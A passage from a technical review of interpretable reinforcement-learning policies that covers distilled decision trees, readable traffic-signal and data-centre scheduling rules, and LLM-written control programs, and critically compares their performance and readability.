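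Distillation did even worse on the harder tasks. Marton and colleagues used a simplified version of VIPER, which they found performed about as well as the original for small trees. On LunarLander, its trees scored −197 with about 60 nodes and −150 with about 292. On Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright and balances it, the smaller trees scored −1,251 and the larger ones −854, both far below SYMPOL's −323. Trees of both sizes did slightly better than SYMPOL on the continuous version of MountainCar, as did the larger ones on Acrobot.

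Larger trees can sometimes perform almost as well as neural networks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree reached 96% of the neural network's score, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. *MoËT* (2019) deepened VIPER's trees until their performance stopped improving, and found that mixtures of several trees did better on LunarLander.

Long tasks are also hard for distilled policies, because a mistake can affect everything that follows. If a pole falls early in an episode, the agent loses all the remaining reward. Bastani and colleagues show that in such tasks the upper bound on DAgger's loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. VIPER's bound grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the tree makes few mistakes in critical states.

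None of the policies in the table works from images. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, which presents SYMPOL as one use of a more general training method, Marton (2026) says that tree-based models struggle with images and text. A test on a single pixel is rarely useful because a pixel rarely means much on its own. In the thesis's experiment with photographs of skin lesions, a neural network processes the image and trees handle only the patient's data.

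The thesis also shows the limits of a single tree when there are many inputs. Combining many trees raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.79 on 19 classification problems, some with hundreds of inputs. These weren't control tasks, but someone building an agent with many sensors would probably face the same choice between one readable tree and a more accurate collection of trees.

### General methods and single-task policies

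VIPER, SYMPOL and BASIL can each produce policies for many tasks, unlike the single-task algorithms that the 2020 survey describes. BASIL used the same settings for population size, mutation and number of rules in all three of its tasks. SYMPOL can replace the neural policy in a standard PPO program, and training it for a million steps took less than 30 seconds on average.

Each policy fits only one task. A CartPole rule about the pole's angle is meaningless in MountainCar, which has no pole. Ordinary neural policies have the same limitation, since their inputs and actions are specific to the task they were trained on. With either kind, researchers have to run the training again for a new task.

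Some of the general methods also need new knowledge about each task. BASIL selects its thresholds from a list suited to the task, and VIPER needs a trained teacher. The search for racing programs depends most on such knowledge. Its sketch of PID controllers suits a car that should stay near the centre of a track, but a task without a fixed target would need a different one.

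## Readable policies for traffic lights and data-centre scheduling

A readable policy has more practical value for traffic lights and data centres than for balancing a simulated pole, because engineers have to check, correct and answer for the controllers they install. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, expect transport agencies to reject neural controllers for this reason, even if those controllers reduce congestion.

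### What a signal controller decides

A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight. The controller's state usually includes the current phase and, for each lane, the number of waiting and approaching vehicles, their waiting times and their speeds. Its action is the next phase.

Researchers judge a traffic-light controller by the average delay per vehicle at an intersection or the average time vehicles take to travel through a network, and lower is better for both.

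### A formula for an intersection in Utah

Ault and colleagues' controller scores each combination of compatible phases and gives the green light to the one with the highest score. They require that an increase in any input either always raises a given score or always lowers it. If the green light moves from eastbound to southbound traffic, an engineer can then trace the change to particular queues or waiting times. However, a rule that gave longer queues a lower score would also meet this requirement.

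In a simple example from the paper, the controller chooses between westbound and eastbound traffic:

| Movement | Queue | Approaching | Waiting time | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, straight | 0 | 2.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.43 |
| Westbound, left turn | 3.64 | 0.77 | 4.65 | 11.04 | 20.10 |
| Eastbound, straight | 1.25 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Eastbound, left turn | 5.32 | 1.67 | 10.34 | 0 | 17.33 |

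(The paper describes the entries as weights, but they add up exactly to its two final scores, so they seem to be weights multiplied by measurements.)

Westbound traffic scores 22.53 and eastbound traffic 19.31, so the westbound light stays green even though eastbound cars are waiting to turn left. The main reason is the speed of the cars approaching the westbound left turn. If the eastbound turning lane is too short for its queue, an engineer can raise the weight on that queue. Raising it by two-thirds would be enough to change this decision.

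The formula they tested is much larger. It has six measurements per phase, each with a weight and an exponent, and extra terms for the time lost when the lights change. This adds up to 352 adjustable numbers for the test intersection. A person could trace one decision but would struggle to predict the controller's behaviour in general.

Ault and colleagues simulated a busy intersection in Murray, Utah, using vehicle counts from three days in 2019. They compared the formula with a DQN and with an actuated controller, a common type that uses sensors to adjust the length of each green light.

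An evolutionary search, one of several methods used to tune the formula, produced delays competitive with the DQN's on all three days and up to 30% lower than the actuated controller's. But on the medium-traffic day, the search needed more than 4,000 simulated days to settle, and some of the settings it tried left vehicles stuck at the end of the day.

A faster method trained a DQN alongside the formula and adjusted the formula to choose the same phases as the DQN. In light and medium traffic, the formula beat the actuated controller after one day of training and eventually reduced delay by up to 19.4%. The ordinary DQN still did better. The gap probably came mostly from the training method rather than the formula's readability, because the evolutionary search had found better settings for the same formula.

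The formula's design mattered, though. Two more generic kinds of formula failed to clear all the traffic by the end of the simulated day.

### Shorter rules written by a language model

Later methods search for the formula itself. π-Light, from 2024, explores possible programs with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out branches of a tree and spends more time on the promising ones. GPLight+ evolves its formulas. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, point out that such methods start from scratch and need a lot of simulation. Their own method distils rules from neural controllers that are already trained:

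1. A language model writes functions that score each phase.
2. A program rejects functions that crash or break basic traffic principles, and the language model repairs them.
3. An optimiser adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each phase at each intersection, so that the rule agrees more often with the neural controller.
4. The method scores each rule on this agreement and on travel time, then asks the language model to improve the rules.

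The traffic principles encode knowledge of the task. For example, more waiting cars must never lower a phase's score, and a phase must not lose points for already being green. The program checks these principles only on sampled traffic states, so a rule could still break them in other states.

One of the resulting rules, for an intersection in Hangzhou, depends on "pressure", which is roughly the queue before the intersection minus the queue after it. The score rises with a phase's total pressure and with the highest pressure in any one direction. In this example, the bonuses and penalties in the "Adjustment" column are real, but the other numbers are invented:

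| Phase | Total pressure | Highest pressure | Already green | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.34 | 1.36 |

The light changes to phase 3 by only a narrow margin, although phase 3 has more than twice the pressure. An engineer can see that the adjustments narrowed the margin and decide whether they make sense. The adjustments come from imitating the neural controller, and rules without them had slightly better travel times on average across 175 tests.

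At this intersection, vehicles took 84.0 seconds on average with the rule, 86.0 with the neural controller and 104.0 with MaxPressure, a well-known rule designed by people.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated road networks, each with five patterns of traffic. This table shows average travel times in seconds for two of the neural controllers, MPLight and CoLight, and for the rules distilled from them:

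| Network | MPLight | Its rules | CoLight | Its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1 | 101 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 122 | 122 | 122 | 124 |
| Hangzhou 3 | 83 | 82 | 80 | 82 |
| Atlanta | 249 | 236 | 311 | 311 |
| Jinan | 297 | 308 | 1,109 | 938 |
| Los Angeles | 588 | 580 | 846 | 853 |
| Manhattan | 195 | 198 | 1,669 | 608 |

The rules reduced travel time by 11.5% on average compared with CoLight, but almost all of this came from Jinan and Manhattan, where CoLight did very badly. The comparison with MPLight is more informative because MPLight did reasonably well everywhere. The rules were 0.5% better than MPLight on average, which is effectively a tie, and they also roughly tied with it on traffic patterns that the search hadn't used.

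Other neural controllers were harder to match. Rules distilled from TinyLight had 8% longer travel times on average. EcoLight chooses only between keeping the current phase and moving to the next, and its rules were 18% worse even though they made the same choice 84% of the time. Xie and colleagues attribute this to switching mistakes that accumulate. When they selected rules only for agreement with the neural controllers, travel times were 14% worse on average, whereas selecting only for travel time made them 13% better. VIPER's designers had already pointed out that a decision tree that copies a neural policy more closely can perform worse.

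A rule that scores current traffic may also fail to account for later effects. *SignalClaw* (2026), which evolves readable signal rules with a language model, suggests adding rules based on whether clearing a queue now would prevent a blockage 30 seconds later. This could narrow a gap with reinforcement learning, which learns from delayed effects.

### Small enough for cheap hardware, but untested on roads

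Many intersections have only simple computers, so a small policy is useful even if nobody reads it. FRAP, another of the neural controllers, has 5,476 bytes of parameters and needs about 184,000 arithmetic operations per decision. The rules distilled from it need 47 bytes and 80 operations on average. Those distilled from MPLight need 28 bytes, enough to store seven numbers.

These figures exclude the program code and the work of turning sensor readings into inputs. Xie and colleagues compare them with the limits of two cheap microcontrollers, but only as a reference, and they don't report running the rules on either chip.

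No one appears to have tested any of these signal policies on a real road. Ault and colleagues used real vehicle counts but simulated the drivers in SUMO. Xie and colleagues used another simulator, CityFlow, and warn that good results there don't guarantee safe deployment. The experiments in *SymLight* (2025) rely on public datasets, although its title includes the word "deployable".

A real intersection would add problems that these scores don't measure. Ault and colleagues assume that sensors can count the vehicles in every lane and measure their speeds and waiting times, and their inputs don't include pedestrians. A faulty sensor could make any controller behave badly, but a readable rule would at least help an engineer find the input responsible.

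### The scheduling rule that Google deployed

Google has deployed a readable policy at large scale in its data centres. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded, because no new job can use it.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that uses language models to improve programs. An early version of it found a new function for ranking the machines that could run a job:

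score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would use. Borg assigns the job to the machine with the highest score, though other objectives also affect the choice.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
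| B | 5 | 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |
| C | 40 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B has a very low score because the job would leave it with one core and 72 GB of memory, most of which would probably go unused. The terms m/c and c/m penalise this kind of imbalance. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, so C scores higher than A.

The label "residual" is confusing even in this short function, because it suggests what would be left over, while the two shares measure what the job would use.

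The search started from the function Google already used. Gemini language models received earlier programs with their scores and proposed changes to the code. A simulator scored each new version on records of past jobs and machines, and a database kept good and varied versions for later prompts. Engineers tested the winning function on recent data that the search hadn't used.

People therefore supplied a lot of the solution. They chose the inputs, provided a working function and built the simulator. They also limited the harm a bad function could do. Borg applies the function only to machines with room for the job, so a bad one could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine that was unable to run it.

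Novikov and colleagues report that the new function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the function had been in production for over a year.

According to the paper, Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The function depends on only two numbers, so a single chart can show its score for every possible case. Engineers couldn't do this for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. But the paper doesn't describe a deep reinforcement learning agent or give scores for one, so we can't tell how strong the alternative was.

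The 0.7% is a gain over an earlier scoring function, not over a neural network. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg already chose machines by scoring them, and its later scoring method was designed to reduce gaps in resource use.

AlphaEvolve found this function through evolutionary program search, without training a reinforcement learning agent. The result is good evidence that a readable policy can be useful in production, but it doesn't show whether training transparent agents by reinforcement learning works well.

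### What deployment adds

A simulator that replays old jobs can't show how a new rule will perform when workloads change or the rule interacts with the rest of the system. Google's measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and Google says the gain has continued. None of the traffic-light policies has such evidence from deployment.

However, Google's reports leave out much of what an outsider would need to check the claim:

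- how much capacity was stranded before the change
- the code and score of the previous function
- how Google measured the 0.7%, and how much it varied
- which deep reinforcement learning agent it considered, if it built one
- whether engineers ever used the function's readability to fix a problem

Google also has a commercial interest in the result. Google Cloud repeats the 0.7% figure under the heading "Proven impact at Google" on a page that promotes AlphaEvolve to businesses. The figure may well be accurate, but outsiders don't have the data to verify it.

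### Coding models that write whole policies

In 2026, several teams used language models to write complete policies for games and control tasks, and compared the programs directly with deep reinforcement learning. The language model writes a program and revises it based on how well it performs. The finished program then runs without the language model.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, tried this on six Atari games. Their first program for Pong moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and often arrived late. After seeing this, the language model changed the target:

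target = ball height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

If the ball is at height 100 and moves 3 pixels per step, the paddle now aims for 115. The language model also made the paddle stop closer to its target, and the score rose from −8 to 18. Unlike the SCoBots that tracked the opponent's paddle, this program explicitly follows the ball.

The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. After 20 million steps, PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the programs still won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. But Ahmed and colleagues report the best episode from each run, which can make a policy with variable scores look better than it usually is. The programs also received lists of objects with their positions and speeds.

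Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave a language model Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward, but not the rules for how actions change the state. The programs it wrote matched or beat the best of several deep reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 of 19 environments. Those 15 included simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and motorway merging, as well as two grid worlds that neither approach solved. The programs did worse on simulated robots that required precise control of each joint.

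The language model had probably seen many of these environments in its training data. In one case, it reproduced the layout of a maze from public documentation, so the researchers replaced the maze with a new one. They also created random grid worlds to reduce this advantage. Even with a short prompt, the model can therefore use a great deal of task knowledge from training.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, went further and let OpenAI's coding agent Codex read the source code of each environment. Its programs beat standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on 15 of 16 tasks. To see how much the source code helped, the researchers repeated the experiment without it. Each row averages four tasks:

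| Tasks | Deep RL | Program without source code | Program with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, win rate | 43% | 92% | 96% |
| Grid navigation, success rate | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Landing and walking, score | 122 | 195 | 212 |

Most of the advantage remained without the source code. The coding agent's general knowledge and its ability to learn from feedback were apparently enough for many tasks.

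The baselines were not always strong. The StarCraft baseline was trained for only about 2 million steps, and on one of the four maps it never won. Some of the navigation tasks require an agent to remember what it saw earlier, and the programs stored this information while the DQN had difficulty with it. The programs did worse on both walking tasks than DreamerV3, a stronger algorithm that learns to predict its environment.

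In other tests, Codex had to work from fixed recordings, without trying its programs in the environment. The programs had the best average scores on maze and kitchen tasks. On nine robot locomotion tasks, however, they averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best deep reinforcement learning algorithm. On six tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17, compared with 35 for a network that simply imitated the recorded actions.

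Some of the programs are easy to understand. In one StarCraft battle, a ranged unit retreats when an enemy melee unit comes within 2.8 map units, and the melee units all use the same formula to choose a target, so they tend to attack the same enemy. But the code contains an unexplained number that shifts the direction of retreat during the first 25 steps.

In other cases, readers can learn very little about the strategy from the code. For a simulated running robot, Codex wrote a program that fits a statistical model called kernel ridge regression to 10,000 recorded steps. The fitting code is readable, but the robot's movements depend on numbers the program calculates from the data, and those are about as hard to interpret as a neural network's weights.

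## Why transparent designs are tied to one task

Most transparent agents start with information that people prepared for one task. The table compares examples of each design. The last column lists what people would have to redo to use the design on a different task, apart from retraining, which every agent would need.

| Agent | Supplied by hand | Learned or found by search | To redo for a new task |
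|---|---|---|---|
| Relational attention agent | Almost nothing about the task | Policy and attention weights | Network layout and settings |
| Symbolic Q-learning | Type and position of every object | A Q-table for each pair of types | Object list |
| Ms. Pac-Man agent | Object positions, reward weights, ghost penalty | Values for reaching each position | All three |
| SQDDPG | Almost nothing about the task | Credits and policies | Little, if several agents share a reward |
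| Guided SCoBots | Object list, choice of relations and actions, sometimes an extra reward | Decision tree | All of these |
| Racing program | A sketch made of PID controllers | Numbers and if-then tests | The sketch |
| Traffic-light rules | Lane measurements, traffic principles, trained neural controllers | Scoring rule and adjustments | All three |
| Google's scheduling function | Inputs, a working function, a simulator | A new formula | All three |

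The relational agent and SQDDPG needed the least human input, and their decisions are also the hardest to read. The agents with readable decisions all relied on someone naming the relevant objects or measurements. This is true even of pole balancing, where SYMPOL can learn a readable tree with the same procedure it uses on other tasks, because the simulator's designers had already named the pole's angle and the cart's speed as measurements.

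### Training for one task and designing for one task

Moving the transparent Ms. Pac-Man agent to Skiing would mean choosing new object types, reward weights and positions to reach before training could start. DeepMind didn't have to describe either game to MuZero before training it. Neural agents also need new training for each task, so the transparent design is responsible only for the extra preparation.

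*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* doesn't distinguish between retraining an agent for a new task and redesigning it. It says that most researchers built an algorithm for one specific task, yet its summary table lists more than one test task for five of the eleven transparent methods. The Shapley method, for example, has three. The range of tasks is narrow, though, since seven of the table's 15 entries are games and four are robotics.

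The larger survey by Saulières covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, but it doesn't show how common single-task designs are, because its tables sort methods by the form of their explanations and don't count tasks or domains. Of the 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly, 20 divide a task into subtasks, 12 use rules, 10 use decision trees, 5 use graphs, 4 use equations and 3 use programs.

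The survey describes methods at both extremes. A 2021 method works only when the state is a grid that the agent moves around in. MOREL, from 2018, learns to pick out moving objects in a game's images without labels, and its designers tested it on 59 Atari games. MOREL fits the pattern in the first table because people can see which objects it has found but not how it chooses a move.

The survey's claim is therefore too strong if it means that each method works on only one task. It is more accurate for methods that make the decisions themselves readable.

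### Readable policies need a vocabulary

A readable rule uses terms that belong to its task. The Seaquest rule "if oxygen is low, surface" means nothing in Pong.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a more general version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that interpretability is specific to a domain, so it can't have an all-purpose definition. An interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or reflects what people know about the domain. In the traffic-light formula by Ault and colleagues, for example, each measurement can push a score in only one direction. Rudin also acknowledges that such models can take a lot of effort and expertise to build.

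If Rudin is right, each domain requires some work of its own, but people might not have to repeat that work for every task within the domain.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019) are unusually open in *SDRL* about how much their agent depends on such work. They assume that an expert can fairly easily describe how a task works at a high level, if inaccurately, and that object-recognition software is fairly easy to build.

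They tested the agent on the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down to a key, worth 100 points, and carry it back up to a door, worth 300. This takes more than 200 moves, and an ordinary DQN often scores 0. The agent, called SDRL, works as follows:

1. A planner uses hand-written rules to put subtasks in order, such as "go to the lower right ladder, then the lower left ladder, then the key".
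2. A separate DQN for each subtask learns the joystick moves and earns a reward when it completes the subtask.
3. Another component scores the subtasks. A subtask gets a penalty of 100 if its DQN succeeds less than 90% of the time over 100 episodes. A reliable one costs only 10, which favours short plans.
4. The planner uses these scores to look for a better plan, and the process repeats.

The final plan has seven subtasks, three to reach the key and four to return and open the door. The plan is easy to understand, although the DQNs still choose every move. To make the plan possible, Lyu and colleagues named six locations, wrote the rules that connect them, and built custom software to find the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in the image.

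Lyu and colleagues argue that people can easily adapt such a description to another problem, because many tasks involve moving between places and using objects. Their other test, in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, also involves both. But they don't report how long either description took to write, and the taxi moved on a 5-by-5 grid that required no image recognition. A rule like "moving to a place puts you there" carries over from one task to the other, but the list of ladders, the software that finds them and the trained DQNs don't.

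The taxi experiment does show that one vocabulary can serve several tasks. The taxi initially earned 50 points for delivering the passenger and 10 for collecting a coupon, and lost one for each move. Every 2,000 episodes, the delivery reward fell by 5. Once it reached 15, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to this policy, while the two other methods in the comparison kept their old routes. Nobody had to rewrite SDRL's description, because the places and objects were still the same.

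### Supplied knowledge also makes the task easier

Designers have another reason to tailor an agent to one task. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the knowledge that makes an agent readable can also raise its score.

SDRL's results fit this explanation. It reached the room's maximum of 400 points after about 1.5 million samples, while a similar agent without the planner still couldn't do so reliably after 2.5 million. Lyu and colleagues think their subtasks were easier to learn than the other agent's, which is a benefit of the supplied knowledge, not of readability. The result is also far from the state of the art for the whole game, where Agent57 later beat the human score.

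Sometimes the knowledge that designers supply contains most of the answer. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra and De Raedt, 2023) describes an agent called DERRL that learns if-then rules from facts about objects. In its traffic-light task, one of the supplied facts is which lane has the most traffic, and the agent learned to give that lane a green light. The rule is clear and sensible, but it adds little to the fact the designers chose.

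Neural agents don't always gain as much from task knowledge. Object positions barely helped a neural agent in Ms. Pac-Man, but local facts let a small network match or beat the readable programs in most of the Karel tasks. Task knowledge therefore explains part of the good scores, but how much it helps also depends on whether the agent's design can use it.

### Small policies and built-in assumptions

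Size also makes it hard for one policy to cover many tasks and stay readable. VIPER's tree for CartPole has three nodes, while its tree for Pong has 769. A single tree for both would need a test to tell the tasks apart, followed by both original trees, because the tasks have almost nothing in common. A neural network can also grow with the number of tasks, but it isn't designed to be readable.

Saulières describes a method that needs only two rules to learn a good policy for CartPole or MountainCar. Another method represents a policy as a set of logical clauses, but needs so many of them that the policy becomes harder to interpret.

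This explains why we shouldn't expect a single readable policy to cover every Atari game, but not why people have to redesign the agent for each game, since a general method could produce a separate small policy for each one.

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a more technical reason: many methods rely on assumptions about the environment or the learning algorithm, and stop working when those assumptions are false. For instance, reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of parts, and Shapley credits need several agents with a shared reward. Some learning algorithms also use one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, so an explanation built for a single network may not fit them.

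However, these assumptions limit a method to a type of task rather than a single task. MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, used reward decomposition on eight control tasks. Opaque algorithms have similar limits. A DQN calculates one Q-value for each possible action, so it isn't directly suited to a steering wheel that can turn to any angle.

The survey recommends more work on general tools, and gives LIME and SHAP as examples to follow. Both estimate how much each input affects a model's output, and they work on many kinds of model because they don't require the model to be readable. They provide post hoc explanations, so they can't make an agent transparent. They also still need a vocabulary, because telling an engineer that a particular queue mattered is much more useful than listing the pixels that mattered.

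### Benchmarks that come with names

Researchers' choice of test tasks probably strengthens the pattern, though the evidence for this is indirect. Games and grid worlds contain a few distinct objects, and software such as OCAtari can list them. A researcher who wants readable rules can start with these tasks and avoid the harder problem of finding meaningful objects in camera images. All five tasks in Hazra and De Raedt's paper provide the state as a list of facts, such as which block is on top of which.

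Researchers also face little pressure to try a method on someone else's task, since most of the papers that Saulières examined don't compare their explanations with another method's. But games also take little compute to simulate, and researchers who build opaque agents use them too, so the popularity of games alone isn't evidence that researchers are avoiding harder tasks.

### Learning the rules

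DERRL removes one part of the manual work, because it learns its own rules. People supply the predicates, such as "X is on top of a stack", and the agent learns which of them belong in the rule for each action. It gives every possible condition a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the condition belongs in the rule. It then samples a rule and scores how well the rule fits the current situation:

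score = max(0, total weight of the true conditions − number of conditions + 1)

Suppose a rule has two conditions, with weights of 0.8 and 0.7. If both are true, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. If only the first is true, the sum is −0.2, so the score is 0. The agent is more likely to take actions with high scores, and it adjusts the weights based on its rewards.

In one task, Hazra and De Raedt trained DERRL to put block a on block b, with three blocks in total. It learned two rules:

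- If block X is at the top of a stack, move X to the floor.
- If blocks X and Y are both at the top and the goal is to put X on Y, move X onto Y.

These rules don't name any particular block, so they also work for other goals and more blocks. The table shows average rewards for DERRL and an ordinary neural network on this task and on one with keys and doors:

| Test | DERRL | Neural network | Random policy |
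|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, as in training | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.18 |
| Blocks, new goal | 0.96 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Blocks, different number of blocks | 0.92 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Keys and doors, as in training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Keys and doors, more of each | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The neural network did as well or better on the training tasks but failed almost completely when the tasks changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair in the blocks task, because the network trained on only one goal and never had to handle others, whereas DERRL's rules treat all blocks alike by design. Even so, the result shows that a readable policy can transfer to new tasks better than an opaque one, as long as the new tasks are described by the same predicates.

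A new domain still requires a lot of preparation. For each of the five tasks, people supplied the predicates, background facts, constraints that rule out redundant conditions, and a limit on the number of rules per action. The agent with the keys also had ready-made actions such as "go to" and "pick up". Hazra and De Raedt leave learning from raw sensor data to future work.

GRAIL does the reverse: it learns what its predicates mean but starts with ready-made rules.

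### Learning the stages of a task

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) try to remove the need for people to label events. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages, with the reward for moving from each stage to the next. If a robot has to visit two offices in order and then return to its starting point, the machine tracks which visits the robot has completed. The agent learns separate Q-values for each stage, so it can behave differently in the same place depending on what it has already done.

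Earlier reward machines need a labelling function, which is a hand-written program that reports events such as "the robot is in the left office". Krug and Neider instead use conditions on the robot's coordinates, such as "x is between 5 and 6, and y is between 5 and 6". Their algorithm can learn these conditions:

1. It starts with a machine that has only one stage and begins to learn a policy.
2. It compares the rewards that the machine predicts with the ones the agent receives.
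3. When they differ, it saves the episode and searches for the machine with the fewest stages that matches every saved episode.
4. It restarts policy learning with the new machine.

On a grid version of the office task, the algorithm found the best policy. When the robot could occupy any position, not just whole squares, it found a good policy but not the best one. The learned boundaries of the first office were still within about 0.002 of the real ones. The algorithm also learned a good policy for a version of MountainCar in which the car has to climb the right hill, slow down in the valley and then climb the left hill.

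To use the algorithm, people choose a template for the conditions and the number of conditions per stage, although Krug and Neider describe it as needing only the standard output of an environment. In these experiments, the template is a range for each input, or everything outside those ranges. The proof that the algorithm finds an equivalent machine assumes that the template can express the real conditions, but a single range each for x and y couldn't describe a room with a diagonal wall.

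The same template worked for both the office and the car, which brings the method closer to ordinary single-task training. But both tasks have inputs that people can already interpret, such as position and speed. A person would learn very little from a range for each pixel in a camera image. The method also makes only the rewards readable, while Q-tables or neural networks still choose the moves.

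### Reusing what an agent has learned

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Boolean task algebra, a 2020 method that lets an agent combine tasks using "and", "or" and "not". For example, an agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue objects that aren't squares, with no further training. A person can read the combination as a formula. But the only new tasks the agent can perform without more training are combinations of old ones, so it would have to be trained to collect heavy objects, for example.

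Language models may make transparent designs even less tied to one task, because they can write rules and predicates for a new task in minutes. The model in Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's experiments had general knowledge of many domains, so nobody had to write separate rules for each one. However, it still needed a description of the states and actions, so people had already decided what its programs could refer to.

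## Independent tests of performance and readability

Most of the scores so far come from researchers testing agents they had designed. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, instead compared several kinds of policy on the same tasks and measured how hard each one was to read. (Delfosse also worked on SCoBots, but the comparison doesn't include them.)

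### Fifteen designs on sixteen tasks

The researchers took neural agents that other people had already trained and used DAgger and similar methods to distil them into simpler policies. They tried 15 designs:

- a linear policy, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results
- ordinary decision trees in five sizes
- "oblique" trees in five sizes, whose tests can combine inputs, as in "is height + 2 × speed below 1?"
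- small neural networks in four sizes

The tasks were eight control problems such as CartPole and LunarLander, four simulated robots, and four Atari games with lists of objects as input. The researchers trained about 40,000 policies, but only about 400 were for Atari.

Working out a single action and reading the whole policy can take a person very different amounts of work. In a large decision tree, one action uses only one branch. Kohler and colleagues therefore measured both the time a computer needs to choose an action and the size of the policy in bytes.

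Software libraries can process a long list of numbers in one step, which makes a large policy look as simple as a small one. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python code that does one operation at a time. Their linear policy for MountainCar became three scores:

push left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

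Here p is the car's position and v is its velocity, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. If v is −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Computing the scores takes six multiplications. A tree that only checks whether v is above 0 chooses the same action in both cases with one comparison, so it would do better on both measures.

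### No design wins everywhere

Trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Which design is more readable depends on whether a person wants to check one action or understand the whole policy.

Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the control problems, while trees tended to do best on Atari. A small network had the best balance of reward and readability on LunarLander, and a tree had the best balance on Pong. Up to a point, making a LunarLander policy more readable did not lower its reward. In Pong, the least readable policies failed to solve the game.

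Harder tasks were a problem for all the designs. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, which have 20 and 17 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be. This is partly a result of how readability was measured, because a linear policy needs a weight for every input.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, also found no overall winner. They distilled neural agents into trees and into logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum for each action, much like the MountainCar policy. The table shows each policy's score as a percentage of its teacher's:

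| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 103% | 107% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 99% | 91% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 82% | 99% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55% | 45% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 46% | 198% |

The 198% suggests a weak teacher. Qian and colleagues also had A2C agents that took the same action throughout Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, so a tree with no tests matched them perfectly.

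### What the measures miss

Kohler and colleagues checked that their two measures of readability, time and size, agreed with earlier user studies, but they didn't test their own policies with people. Those studies had mostly asked people to read classification models. Neither measure depends on whether the inputs mean anything to a reader. In *ReShap*, the first test in the Ms. Pac-Man tree is whether "feature 13", which a neural network computes from the screen, is at most 0.81. Measured by time and size, this test is as readable as one about the distance to a ghost.

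The comparison also doesn't test the policies against the state of the art. A Seaquest policy counted as solving the game if it scored 2,000 points, about 1/500 of Agent57's score. For the robot Hopper, the researchers lowered the usual threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because a standard PPO agent reached only 2,200.

A design that fails in these tests might still work with different training. All 15 designs learned by imitation, and SYMPOL's directly trained trees did much better on LunarLander than distilled trees of similar size.

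### Linear policies that learned to walk

Kohler and colleagues included linear policies partly because of a surprising result from 2017 and 2018. Researchers then commonly tested new algorithms on walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and usually controlled the robots with neural networks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, used this policy instead:

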